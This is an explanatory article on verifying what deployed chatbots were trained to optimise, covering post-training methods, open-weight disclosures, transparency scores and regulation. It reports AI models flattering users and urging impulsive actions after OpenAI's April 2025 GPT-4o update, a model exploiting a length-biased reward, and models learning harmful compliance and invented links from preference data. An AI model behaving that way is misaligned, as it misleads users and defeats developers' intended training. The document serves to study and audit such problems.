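# Verifying what deployed AI models were trained to do, and what open weights disclose

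## Training objectives, post-training and open weights

Verifying a deployed AI model's training means establishing what signals the developer used to shape it, using evidence other than the developer's word. This is difficult because the training run ended before the model was released, and almost nobody outside the developer observed it.

Verification has become a practical matter because AI companies now make fairly specific promises. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI told users that its goal is not to hold their attention. When it announced advertisements the following January, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it added that it does not optimise for time spent in the product. Anthropic says in *Claude’s Constitution*, the document that sets out its intentions for its model Claude, that it wants Claude to be engaging only in the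 way a trusted friend is. The question is how a parent, a hospital buying licences or a regulator could check these promises. *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, a commentary from New York University's Stern business school, raises the same worry about money, asking how users could trust that accuracy came first if a developer trained a model to bring in advertising revenue.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, includes a commitment on time-on-site. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI described this as one of several commitments that "go beyond directly measurable model behavior". If so, no amount of chatting with ChatGPT would be enough to show whether the company has kept it.

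### From raw text to a chatbot

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's architecture and on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Every stage of training adjusts the weights to make some continuations more likely and others less likely. The stages differ in how they determine which continuations to favour.

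In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it better predicts each next token in a huge collection of web pages, books and code. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, estimates that this collection typically contains 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. In one of Lambert's examples, a base model given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was" correctly supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

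Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts and good replies, written by people or other models, and trains the model on them with the same next-token method used in pretraining. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* that normally only the reply counts towards the training loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The model is therefore trained to write replies but not prompts.

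Lambert's introduction includes a prompt to explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old. A fine-tuned model can produce several acceptable answers. Reply A describes the Apollo program culminating in a successful lunar landing in 1969, with astronauts descending in a spacecraft to collect samples. Reply B describes people building a special rocket, and two astronauts who land, walk around and come home safely. An annotator compares the two and picks B. The annotator may be a person, though much of this feedback now comes from other models. The developer stores the prompt, the preferred reply and the rejected one, and many such records make up the preference data. In its basic form, the record doesn't include the reason for the choice, which may have been that a small child could follow B or that it sounded friendlier.

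The developer then trains a reward model on these records. This is commonly a language model with an extra output that gives a single score $r$ for a reply to a prompt. The standard assumption ties scores to choices as follows:

$$P(\text{B beats A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

If the reward model gives B a score of 1.5 and A a score of 0.5, it predicts that annotators will choose B about 73% of the time. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices.

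### The penalised objective

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes replies to a set of prompts, the reward model scores the replies, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. Developers have traditionally not relied on the score alone. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model that maximises a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. For example, if annotators slightly prefer longer replies, the reward model will learn that preference, and unrestrained training can make replies much longer than anyone likes. Lambert's RLHF Book mentions length bias among the method's known problems and calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

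The usual remedy is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, often the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a reply, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The first term is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average, over replies sampled from $\pi$, of the logarithm of the reply's probability under $\pi$ minus the logarithm of its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

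The best solution to this problem has a simple form, which Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives. Take the reference model's probability for each reply, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. To keep the arithmetic small, pretend that A and B are the only possible replies and that the reference model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. With the scores above and $\beta = 1$, the share of B rises to about 64%. With $\beta = 0.25$ it rises to 97%, and with $\beta = 4$ it reaches only 46%. A reward model that favoured B four times as strongly, with $\beta$ back at 1, would also give 97%. The finished probabilities depend on the reward divided by $\beta$, so a strong reward under a heavy penalty and a weak one under a light penalty can end in the same place. (Attempts to work backwards from a model's outputs to its reward start from this same solution.)

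A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with a direct check. The developer compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or runs tests on code. The moon-landing prompt has no answer key, so this method cannot be used for it. The method accounts for a growing share of post-training effort and has changed the formula. Lambert notes that the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and for Moonshot AI's Kimi models leave out the penalty and the reference model's role in it.

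In practice, developers combine these methods. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 that Lambert helped develop, used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, about a million for preference training and some ten thousand prompts for verifiable rewards. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant directly on the preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. If a regulator asked such a developer for its reward model, the developer could truthfully say it had none.

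Commercial developers also combine rewards. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its reinforcement learning uses many signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. OpenAI said that both the set of signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour, but it did not give the weights in that post. "The training objective" of a deployed chatbot is therefore shorthand for a sequence of signals whose weights can change with every update.

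### Five things that discussion runs together

People who argue about what a chatbot is "for" may have any of these in mind:

- the company's commercial aim, such as more subscribers or more daily users;
- its stated design intent, meaning what it tells the public the model should do;
- the training objective, the signal that training actually pushed the model to increase or reduce;
- the resulting behaviour, which users can observe;
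- any goal that the model itself can be said to pursue.

A developer's commercial incentives, stated intent and training objective can differ from one another and from its model's behaviour, as they did in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times and reported that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had by then become an important measure for the product team. OpenAI's Model Spec, which stated how its models were intended to behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, the habit of telling users what pleases them. For the update, OpenAI added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a change to the training objective that neither the product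 team's measure nor the Model Spec would have revealed. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

The diagnosis is OpenAI's own, and nobody outside the company could rerun the training to test it. But it agrees with what employees told the newspaper, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Someone who knew only OpenAI's commercial aim might have suspected it of trying to keep people hooked. Reading only the Model Spec would have led them to predict the opposite of what happened.

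The available evidence does not establish what goal, if any, a model itself has. A model might flatter because training left it with a habit of agreeable phrasing, or because it in some useful sense pursues approval. Both explanations fit the same transcripts. They differ only in new situations, where a model pursuing approval would be expected to change tactics if flattery stopped working. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of the Model Spec that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave unexpectedly elsewhere. It also says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. Similarly, a company's desire for more daily users is not evidence that its model has such a goal.

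### Three routes to engagement optimisation

Engagement optimisation here means training or selecting a model so that people use it for longer, more often or with more messages. There are three ways to do this, and they leave very different evidence.

The direct way is to compute the reward from usage data. A developer has logs of whether each reply led to another message, how long the session lasted and whether the person came back the next day. It can train a reward model to predict any of these and use the prediction as $r$, leaving the rest of the formula unchanged. If families who received the rocket story tended to ask a follow-up question, reply B gets the higher score, and the model learns to write more replies like it. An inspector with the training code and data would have a good chance of finding this, because some file has to connect the reward to the logs.

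A developer can also optimise for engagement through a proxy signal such as ratings. A thumbs-up contains no information about time spent, and a developer can use it in good faith as a sign of quality. OpenAI says the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it also found that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies. Whether agreeable replies keep people talking is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between products and groups of users. A developer can therefore optimise for engagement without intending or knowing it, and an inspector who searched the training code for session lengths would find none.

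The remaining route is selection after training. The developer finishes several versions of a model, gives each to a sample of real users, and releases one that does well on retention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that for the April 2025 update, OpenAI's engineers made many candidates, used intelligence and safety evaluations to narrow them to a handful, and tested those on some users. Users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought HH felt off, but the company released it. OpenAI says that the measures in such tests include ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and that it went ahead because of positive signals from users who had tried the model.

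This last route does not appear in any loss function. Every candidate could have been trained on unobjectionable signals, with no usage data in the code, and the choice among them would still favour whichever one happened to bring people back. If candidates vary randomly and roughly normally in how well they retain users, and the test measures this accurately, the best of five will on average be a little more than one standard deviation above the mean. The effect of one such selection is modest, but the effects can add up when each winner becomes the starting point for the next round. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

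In the same 2025 statement that disclaims any wish to hold attention, OpenAI says that it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful. This is reasonable, since people do return to tools that work, but they also return to things they would rather use less, and a retention figure does not separate the two. A company could choose every release on daily return and still keep a promise not to optimise for time spent. OpenAI also describes its Model Spec commitment as concerning "non-beneficial" time-on-site, so anyone checking it would first have to decide which time was beneficial to the user.

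### Open-weight and fully open models

Some developers let anyone download their models, but how much this helps outsiders verify the training depends on what is released with the weights. An open-weight model has public weights, whether or not the developer has published anything about how it made them. Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma are examples. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Far fewer models are fully open. The machine-learning writer Wolfe, in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, calls weights alone "a shallow snapshot" of the training process.

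With open weights, anyone can calculate exactly how probable the finished model makes replies A and B to the moon-landing prompt. If the developer has also released the base model, anyone can see how much post-training as a whole changed those probabilities. However, the download does not include the record of somebody preferring B, the reward model or the value of $\beta$. With a fully open model such as Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, anyone can look up the preference data, read the reinforcement learning code and, given enough hardware, run the training again.

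Wolfe points out that a developer who discloses all its data has to leave out certain sources to keep a commercial licence, a constraint that developers who disclose nothing don't face. This may help explain why full openness is rare, and may account for part of the performance gap between Olmo 3 and the best open-weight models.

Publishing a model's weights, training data and code does not necessarily disclose how the developer chose among alternatives. The Olmo team chose its pretraining mixture by training many tiny models on different blends of data and comparing their benchmark scores. Outsiders know this because the team described the process in a technical report and published the benchmarks. The weights and final training data would not have revealed it. A developer that chose which version to release by comparing user retention in live tests could publish that version's data, code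 and checkpoints in full without disclosing that it had selected for retention, unless it also published the test results and the rejected versions.

### Confirming an objective and ruling one out

One good piece of evidence can be enough to confirm that a developer used a particular objective. An example is a reward script that reads session lengths, together with a log showing that it ran for the version on sale. Ruling out an objective requires accounting for every stage of post-training, every source of preference data (including the instructions given to annotators and to models used in their place), every reward signal, and every choice between finished versions. It also requires some assurance that the records are complete and belong to the model people are using. A missing file can therefore prevent an objective from being ruled out, even though it would not weaken a confirmation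 based on other files.

A deeper obstacle is that different objectives can favour the same replies, and more records of the same kind would not remove it. An annotator who cares only about clarity picks the rocket story, and a reward computed from follow-up questions favours it too. Both objectives push the model in the same direction on that pair, so the result cannot show which one was used. Telling them apart requires prompts where they favour different replies. When a user says "thanks, that's all", a reward for clarity favours a short goodbye, whereas a reward for further messages favours a new question. Yet a model that asks the question may have learned to do so from annotators who found it polite. This is a problem of identifiability, that is, whether the evidence could single out one objective from its rivals even if there were plenty of it.

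Innocent behaviour is not conclusive either. In the worked example, a reward that clearly favoured reply B raised that reply's share only from 40% to 46% when the penalty was heavy. A developer could likewise train on engagement with a large $\beta$, or do it badly, and end up with a model that behaves much like one trained without that signal. This may hardly matter to users, who are affected by the model's behaviour, but it matters a good deal to a regulator asking whether a company told the truth about its training.

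The wording of a company's claim also affects how hard it is to verify. "We do not optimise for engagement" covers every signal and every release decision, and leaves open whether an unintended proxy counts. "No usage data entered the reward for this version, and we did not compare retention before choosing it" is much narrower, and a company with complete records could in principle demonstrate it to an inspector. It would not exclude the ratings route, so the inspector would have to ask about that separately.

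## What developers publish with open weights, and what they leave out

An open-weight model comes as a folder of files, the largest of which contain the weights. A small configuration file gives the dimensions of the architecture, such as the number of layers, and the tokenizer files specify how to split text into tokens. A chat template formats a conversation as a single piece of text, with markers where each turn begins, and sometimes inserts a default instruction to the model. The folder usually also has a licence and a model card, which is a page describing the model, its benchmark scores and its intended uses. Some developers also publish a technical report.

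Most of these files are for running the model and contain little about how the developer trained it. There are small exceptions. If a chat template told the model to keep the conversation going, for instance, anyone could read the instruction. The model card and technical report do discuss training, but they are the developer's own account. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, both describe fully open releases as the exception.

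### What the missing files would show

For someone trying to work out a model's objective, the preference data is probably the most important omission. An inspector could learn very little from a single record of an annotator preferring one reply over another. With a hundred thousand records, the inspector could count how often the preferred reply ended in a question, or take only the pairs where both replies were correct and look for what distinguished the preferred one. The records might also show whether paid annotators, another model or users of the product made the choices.

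The instructions to annotators would help explain those choices. If they told annotators to prefer replies that encourage a child to ask more, the developer would have made engagement part of the training objective, perhaps for good educational reasons. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that labs normally don't release these instructions. One exception is the set OpenAI released in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. That set was later deleted, and Lambert recovered the copy now online.

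A released reward model would allow more direct tests, because an inspector could give it any pair of replies and compare the scores. For the user who writes "thanks, that's all", the inspector could compare the scores for a short goodbye and a new question, then repeat this over a few thousand farewells. If the developer had combined several signals, the inspector would also need their relative weights to interpret the result.

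Intermediate checkpoints would show when a behaviour appeared. If a model rarely asked follow-up questions after supervised fine-tuning but asked them constantly after reinforcement learning, the inspector would know to request the data and rewards from the reinforcement learning stage. Discarded runs, along with the test results that led the developer to reject them, would show how the developer chose the released version, information that the other files don't contain.

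### Five technical reports compared

In 2025, five Chinese developers published technical reports that describe their post-training in some detail. Most of the models are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Developers usually prepare such a model by fine-tuning it on examples of worked reasoning, a step they call a cold start.

| Model | Stages, in order | Signals or filters named | Left general or unclear |
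|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Cold start; reinforcement learning on reasoning; fine-tuning on filtered outputs; general reinforcement learning | Accuracy, format and keeping to one language | Reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness cover general requests |
| Qwen3 | Cold start; reinforcement learning on reasoning; fine-tuning to add a mode without written reasoning; general reinforcement learning | Checkable answers to difficult questions | The last stage covers 20 tasks, with preference alignment among its aims |
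| GLM-4.5 | Separate expert models for reasoning, chat and agent work, then distillation into one model | A separate training process for each area | How far training shaped the written reasoning in each area |
| MiniMax-M1 | Cold start; reinforcement learning on reasoning, with general tasks gradually mixed in | Correctness and format, then reward models | Few details of the cold start |
| Kimi K2 | Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless examples; reasoning training; reinforcement learning from AI feedback | A heavy penalty on length | Whether the model giving feedback could see the reasoning |

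Developers describe training most exactly for mathematics and code, where the reward is a check that anyone could repeat. An engagement signal would be of little use there. It would matter in open-ended chat, where developers often name only the quality they wanted the score to track, such as helpfulness. The comparisons behind that score may have rewarded something different.

DeepSeek gives some useful detail about its final stage. The helpfulness model scored only the finished reply, while the harmlessness model also assessed the reasoning that led to it. MiniMax disclosed that its reward model favoured long outputs. The model in training learned to exploit this, and the developers had to keep catching the problem and recalibrating the reward. Outsiders would want to find this kind of gap between intention and training objective, and they know about this one because MiniMax chose to report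 it.

The reports also describe filters applied to training samples. DeepSeek removed reasoning that mixed languages or ran to long paragraphs before fine-tuning on the rest. Alibaba's Qwen team removed samples that showed guesswork or whose reasoning disagreed with the final answer. The model learns to imitate the samples that remain. A developer could therefore optimise for engagement during supervised fine-tuning by keeping only conversations in which the user stayed for ten messages, and an inspector who examined only the rewards would miss it.

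A technical report also describes one version of a model, and a developer can quickly change even a standard part of the training method. For example, the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi drop the penalty for drifting from a reference model.

### Why human preference data is so rare

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Lambert's lecture on the same subject says that "very few" do. Both cite NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the leading examples, so the difference may depend on whether those datasets meet the full standard. Either way, an outsider should not expect a typical release to include this material.

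Developers withhold human preference data partly for secrecy, but also because of contract terms and cost. They often buy the data from specialist vendors, and Lambert reports that the default terms often prohibit the buyer from publishing it. A small contract might cost about $500,000 for weekly batches delivered over six weeks, and buyers often discard much of the early material. Since a developer may withhold this data without having anything to hide, withholding it is weak evidence of engagement optimisation.

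Some preference data comes from users. ChatGPT, for example, has shown people two replies and asked which they prefer. Users see the same screen whether the company trains future models on their choices or only uses them to compare models, which Lambert notes depends on the application.

Lambert calls the link from data to behaviour "largely unaudited" because outsiders cannot check whether a trained model reflects the instructions that annotators received.

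Many teams avoid human preference data. They ask another model to judge, or they construct pairs of answers knowing in advance which is better. In one of Lambert's examples, a developer asks a model to describe the ocean in lowercase letters, then asks again without the lowercase requirement. The developer labels the first answer as preferred and the second as rejected. A program can confirm the label, and no vendor contract prevents the developer from publishing the pair.

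### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) shows how common these omissions are. This edition of an annual study by researchers at Stanford and other universities scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover the resources used to build a company's main model (34), the model itself (30), and its distribution and use (36). Seven companies prepared their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator independently, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and the companies could respond before the scores became final.

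The mean score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The mean had been 58 a year earlier, but the fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the indicators were new, several others were stricter, and the set of companies had changed. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven did worse, which is better evidence of declining openness, although that comparison also uses the revised indicators.

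Companies that release weights scored higher on average than those that don't, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for much of that lead. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which Wan and colleagues consider three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the results, puts DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26. OpenAI scored 35 for o3, a closed model, so even a user who had downloaded Qwen's weights could have had less of the information the Index scores than OpenAI published about o3.

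Three of the indicators bear directly on what a developer trained its model to do:

- "Model objectives" asks for a clear description of the learning objective at each disclosed stage, or at least of the nature of the change to the model. Roughly half the companies disclosed their stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions. Meta had earned these points in 2024 and lost them in 2025.
- "Capabilities taxonomy" asks which capabilities the developer specifically optimised for in post-training. Seven of the 13 companies supplied such a list. Others listed things their models could do without saying whether they had trained for them.
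- "Usage data used in training" asks for the main sources of data from the company's own products that went into the model. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored zero on all 12 data-acquisition indicators, including this one, and OpenAI earned one point of the 12.

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek no point on the usage question because the company's privacy policy does not identify which of its products supplied training data. The policy does say that DeepSeek may collect prompts, chat history and feedback. DeepSeek also scored zero on disclosure of its sources of new human-generated data and of the instructions given to the people who produced it.

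A company could earn full marks on usage data without disclosing how it trained on that data. The Index's example of a satisfactory answer is that a company uses data from two sources, its chatbot and its social media platform. That answer would not disclose whether the company used the text of conversations as examples, the ratings as preferences or the length of sessions as a reward. A company can also satisfy the "objectives" indicator by describing an update in general terms. The scores measure disclosure, so a company could in principle earn a point with a clear but incorrect statement.

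IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers, sell mainly to other businesses. Such companies earned about five times as many points on average as other companies on the resources used to build models. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want this information because they take on some of a model's risks, while consumers are less able to use it. This pattern is a problem for anyone worried about engagement, because developers have the most obvious reason to optimise for time spent when they build consumer chatbots.

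Companies also gave reasons for withholding information. Google cited the risks of someone poisoning its training data and of exposing trade secrets. These concerns are plausible for lists of data sources or exact amounts of computing, but they seem weaker as reasons not to answer a narrower question, such as whether any reward used session length.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard case

Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025. Wan and colleagues note that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, the family of open-weight models it released in April 2025. One of those models, Llama 4 Maverick, also shows why it matters which version of a model the evidence describes.

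When Meta released Maverick, it advertised a very high rank on LMArena (now Arena), a public leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous replies. The ranked model was an experimental chat version, which Meta described as optimised for conversationality. The downloadable weights were for a different version. Meta disclosed the difference, though not prominently, and LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model was customised for human preference. The downloadable version placed far lower when LMArena later ranked it.

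This case shows that one model name can cover versions with noticeably different post-training, only one of which outsiders can inspect. It doesn't show that Meta optimised either version for time spent. Outsiders who examined the downloaded weights would have learned little about the version that won the votes. The same problem arises when a company releases weights and also runs a chatbot under the same name, and solving it requires a separate test of which model the company is serving.

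The case also involves selection by preference, which has become a business. Lambert notes in the lecture that Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of launching a service that runs preference comparisons for companies. A developer could use the results to choose between candidate models. Seven companies satisfied the Index's indicator for release stages, but a company can disclose that it tried a model on some users first without disclosing the measure it used to decide whether to release it.

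### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, which under Annex XI must include what the model "is designed to optimise for". If providers describe this fully, the documentation could be one of the most useful sources for checking a claim about whether a model was trained to increase engagement.

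The provider must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or to national authorities when they ask, but the public does not see it. Article 53(2) of the AI Act exempts models from this documentation requirement if they are released under a free and open-source licence and their weights and information about their architecture and use are public. The exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. Publishing the weights of a smaller open-weight model can therefore release its developer from the duty to document the objective, even though the developer does not have to publish the objective.

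The wording is also limited because "designed to optimise for" most naturally refers to the developer's intention. Before April 2025, OpenAI could have answered in good faith that it had designed GPT-4o to be helpful and honest, and an official could not have predicted from that answer how the thumbs-up signal would affect the model. To catch such a case, an authority would have to ask for the individual reward signals and the data behind them.

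Every provider of a general-purpose model, including those that release open-source models, must also publish a summary of the content used for training. The AI Office's template covers both pretraining and post-training, and includes a question about whether the provider trained on data from users' interactions with the model or with its other services. An outsider would learn from a "yes" that chat logs or ratings may have entered training. But the summary is about data sources, so a provider can complete it without describing a reward model or explaining how it chose between versions.

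Wan and colleagues expected this duty to improve public information about training data, with penalties due to begin in August 2026. They had designed the 2025 indicators to match the template's categories, so a later edition of the Index could test that prediction.

### What fully open models add

The Index covers only companies, so it did not score the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit that makes Olmo. With Olmo 3, Ai2 (2026) publishes most of what an ordinary release lacks, including individual preference pairs and intermediate checkpoints. Tülu 3 also has a public preference dataset.

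These projects make up for the shortage of human preference data largely with synthetic data. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes starting with pairs constructed by a rule of thumb, then adding pairs judged by one of OpenAI's GPT models and synthetic multi-turn conversations. The team also adjusted the data to favour shorter replies, to counter length bias. Outsiders can therefore read both the examples and the team's explicit decision about what to reward.

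Repeating the training is possible in principle but expensive. For Olmo 3.1, Ai2 extended one reinforcement learning run by 21 days on 224 GPUs, the processors used for training, which took roughly 113,000 GPU-hours. Most people who want to know what the model learned from the data will have to analyse the data instead. The preference dataset, Dolci, contains about 260,000 pairs, too many for anyone to find its objective by reading them.

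The interpretability company Goodfire developed a method for doing this analysis. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from the standard solution to the penalised objective and treat the reward as a combination of separate concepts:

$$\log \pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + K(x)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before preference training and $\pi^{*}$ the model after it. The score $c_i$ measures how far the reply expresses concept $i$, and $K(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For the rocket story, the concepts might be simple words, a warm tone and length. The developer may have wanted only simple words, but if the preferred replies also tended to be warmer and longer, training can push the model towards all three. The formula assumes that the concepts are independent, which real ones often aren't, but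 it shows how a single score can include things that nobody chose to reward.

To find the concepts in Dolci, Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of content. They grouped related features into concepts and grouped the preference pairs by subject. For each pair, a feature counts as $+1$ if it appears only in the preferred reply, $-1$ if it appears only in the rejected one, and $0$ otherwise. Averaging over the features in a concept gives a number $u$ for that pair. The researchers then compared pairs inside a group with pairs outside it:

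$$\Delta = \text{average } u \text{ inside the group} - \text{average } u \text{ outside it}$$

In a hypothetical example, a concept for praising the user averages $0.3$ in pairs about amateur physics theories and $0.05$ in other pairs. The difference of $0.25$ predicts that training will make the model more flattering about physics in particular. Subtracting the average for other pairs matters because preferred replies may be longer on all topics, and longer replies contain more of most concepts.

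The researchers tested their predictions by training Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and measuring how its replies changed. The version of the method that scanned the whole dataset for each concept predicted the changes with an $R^2$ of 0.9, where 1 would mean that the predictions accounted for all the variation. A version that searched for effects tied to particular kinds of prompt reached 0.58. Many of those kinds each made up only about 0.1% of the data, or around 260 pairs. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the figures do not show how well the method would predict behaviour on very different requests.

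Models also learned some plainly unintended behavior from the data. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the work, describes pairs in which the preferred reply complied with a harmful request presented as fiction and the rejected reply refused. After training on these pairs, models complied with harmful requests more often, and the Tülu 3 data had a similar effect on a larger Llama model. Trained models also gave many more web links when asked for help with sensitive subjects, and almost all of the links were invented. The data also included a cluster of requests for fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills fish in a pond, in which the preferred reply contained the scene and the rejected reply declined to write it.

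The result on flattery is the most relevant to engagement. Goodfire expected preference training to make the model more sycophantic, but found roughly no change in its general tests. Sycophancy increased only in particular contexts. For example, when a user proposed nonsensical physics ideas, the trained model praised the user, while the earlier version had replied neutrally. An average over ordinary prompts could also hide a habit of keeping users engaged that appeared only in certain situations, such as when a lonely user tried to say goodnight.

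Goodfire sells a platform based on these methods and so has an interest in their success, but it also tested them on a case where the answer was known. The researchers altered the responses to 5% of the training prompts to mention goblins, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses on a set of test tasks. They could prevent much of this by changing the data or the training. Their corrections worked less well on the invented links and the physics flattery, reducing both but eliminating neither.

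In a related experiment on the older OLMo 2 7B, Goodfire identified preference pairs that seemed responsible for a rise in harmful compliance. Removing them and retraining cut the behaviour by 63%. Keeping the pairs but swapping the preferred and rejected labels cut it by 78%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed too. Repeating the experiment on DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3 would require their developers' preference data.

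Ai2 had documented its process, published the data and presumably did not want to teach a model to invent links or flatter amateur physicists. Its stated intent appears to have been sincere, but did not describe everything the data rewarded. An inspector interested in engagement could run the same kind of comparison on Dolci, looking for groups in which the preferred reply more often ends with a question or an offer to continue. If the inspector found such a group among the pairs judged by the GPT model, the next step would be to ask why that model preferred those replies, but the preference data that shaped its judgement belongs to OpenAI.

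## What can be recovered from the weights themselves

An outsider who cannot see a developer's preference data or reward model can still look for their effects in the weights, if those are public. Researchers mainly do this in two ways. They prompt the finished model so that it writes text resembling its training data, or they compare its internal activity with that of its base model and try to interpret the difference. (Comparing the probabilities that the two models give to replies is a separate approach, which leads to attempts to infer the reward itself.)

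### Prompting with an empty template

The markers in a chat template normally first appear in a model's training data during post-training. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) used this to extract post-training data. They prompted a model with only the marker that separates documents and the marker that opens a user's turn. The model then writes the user's question itself and usually goes on to answer it. The researchers guessed that this text would resemble the post-training data, since the markers had appeared only there.

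The researchers needed the real data to check the guess, so they used OLMo 2, a fully open predecessor of Olmo 3 with 939,000 examples in its supervised fine-tuning set. They generated a million texts from the 13-billion-parameter version and searched the set for the closest match to each. The search used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They scored the similarity of two texts by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives 1 for identical texts. After reading samples at various scores, they counted anything above 0.95 as memorised.

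One generated text was a multiple-choice question about the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432, with five possible answers. OLMo 2's training data contains the same question with the same correct answer but four different wrong ones. The embedding score for the pair was 0.986, but the score from a character-by-character comparison was only 0.699, well below the 0.9 threshold Google used for approximate copying in Gemini 2.5. By that standard, almost none of the 100,000 generations the researchers checked counted as memorised. They estimate that string matching undercounts the extractable data at least tenfold.

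Barbero and colleagues present the extraction results as distributions of scores, not as a single rate. In a smaller test of 1,000 generations, the average best match scored 0.892 with the template and 0.857 with the document marker alone. The template brought the text closer to the training data, but the average was still below the threshold. The model was more likely to reproduce an example if similar text had appeared in earlier stages of training, or if the fine-tuning set contained several versions of the same problem. Rare material, such as a few hundred conversations with lonely users in a set of a million examples, might therefore never be extracted.

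A high score can also mislead. OLMo 2 wrote a problem about Emily, who was 54 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her brother. The training set has a problem about an Emily who was 55 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her sister, and the pair scored 0.95. School problems often look like this, so a model might produce a close match without having memorised that example. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) recommends negative controls for extraction studies, which means running the same procedure on text from outside the training data, where any hit must be a false positive. It adds that researchers often find it hard to confirm that a text was left out of training, even when they know some of the training data.

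The researchers also tested whether the extracted data could replace the original. They fine-tuned the smaller OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples, which they had filtered and processed with Gemini 2.5, and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on the original data. The model trained on extracted data did slightly better on school mathematics (78% against 74%) and about as well on a broad test of knowledge, but much worse on following instructions (50% against 66%). This is good evidence that the extracted data is useful, but weaker evidence that it is authentic, because developers routinely get good results from synthetic examples that were never in the original model's training set.

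### Recovering prompts without the reward

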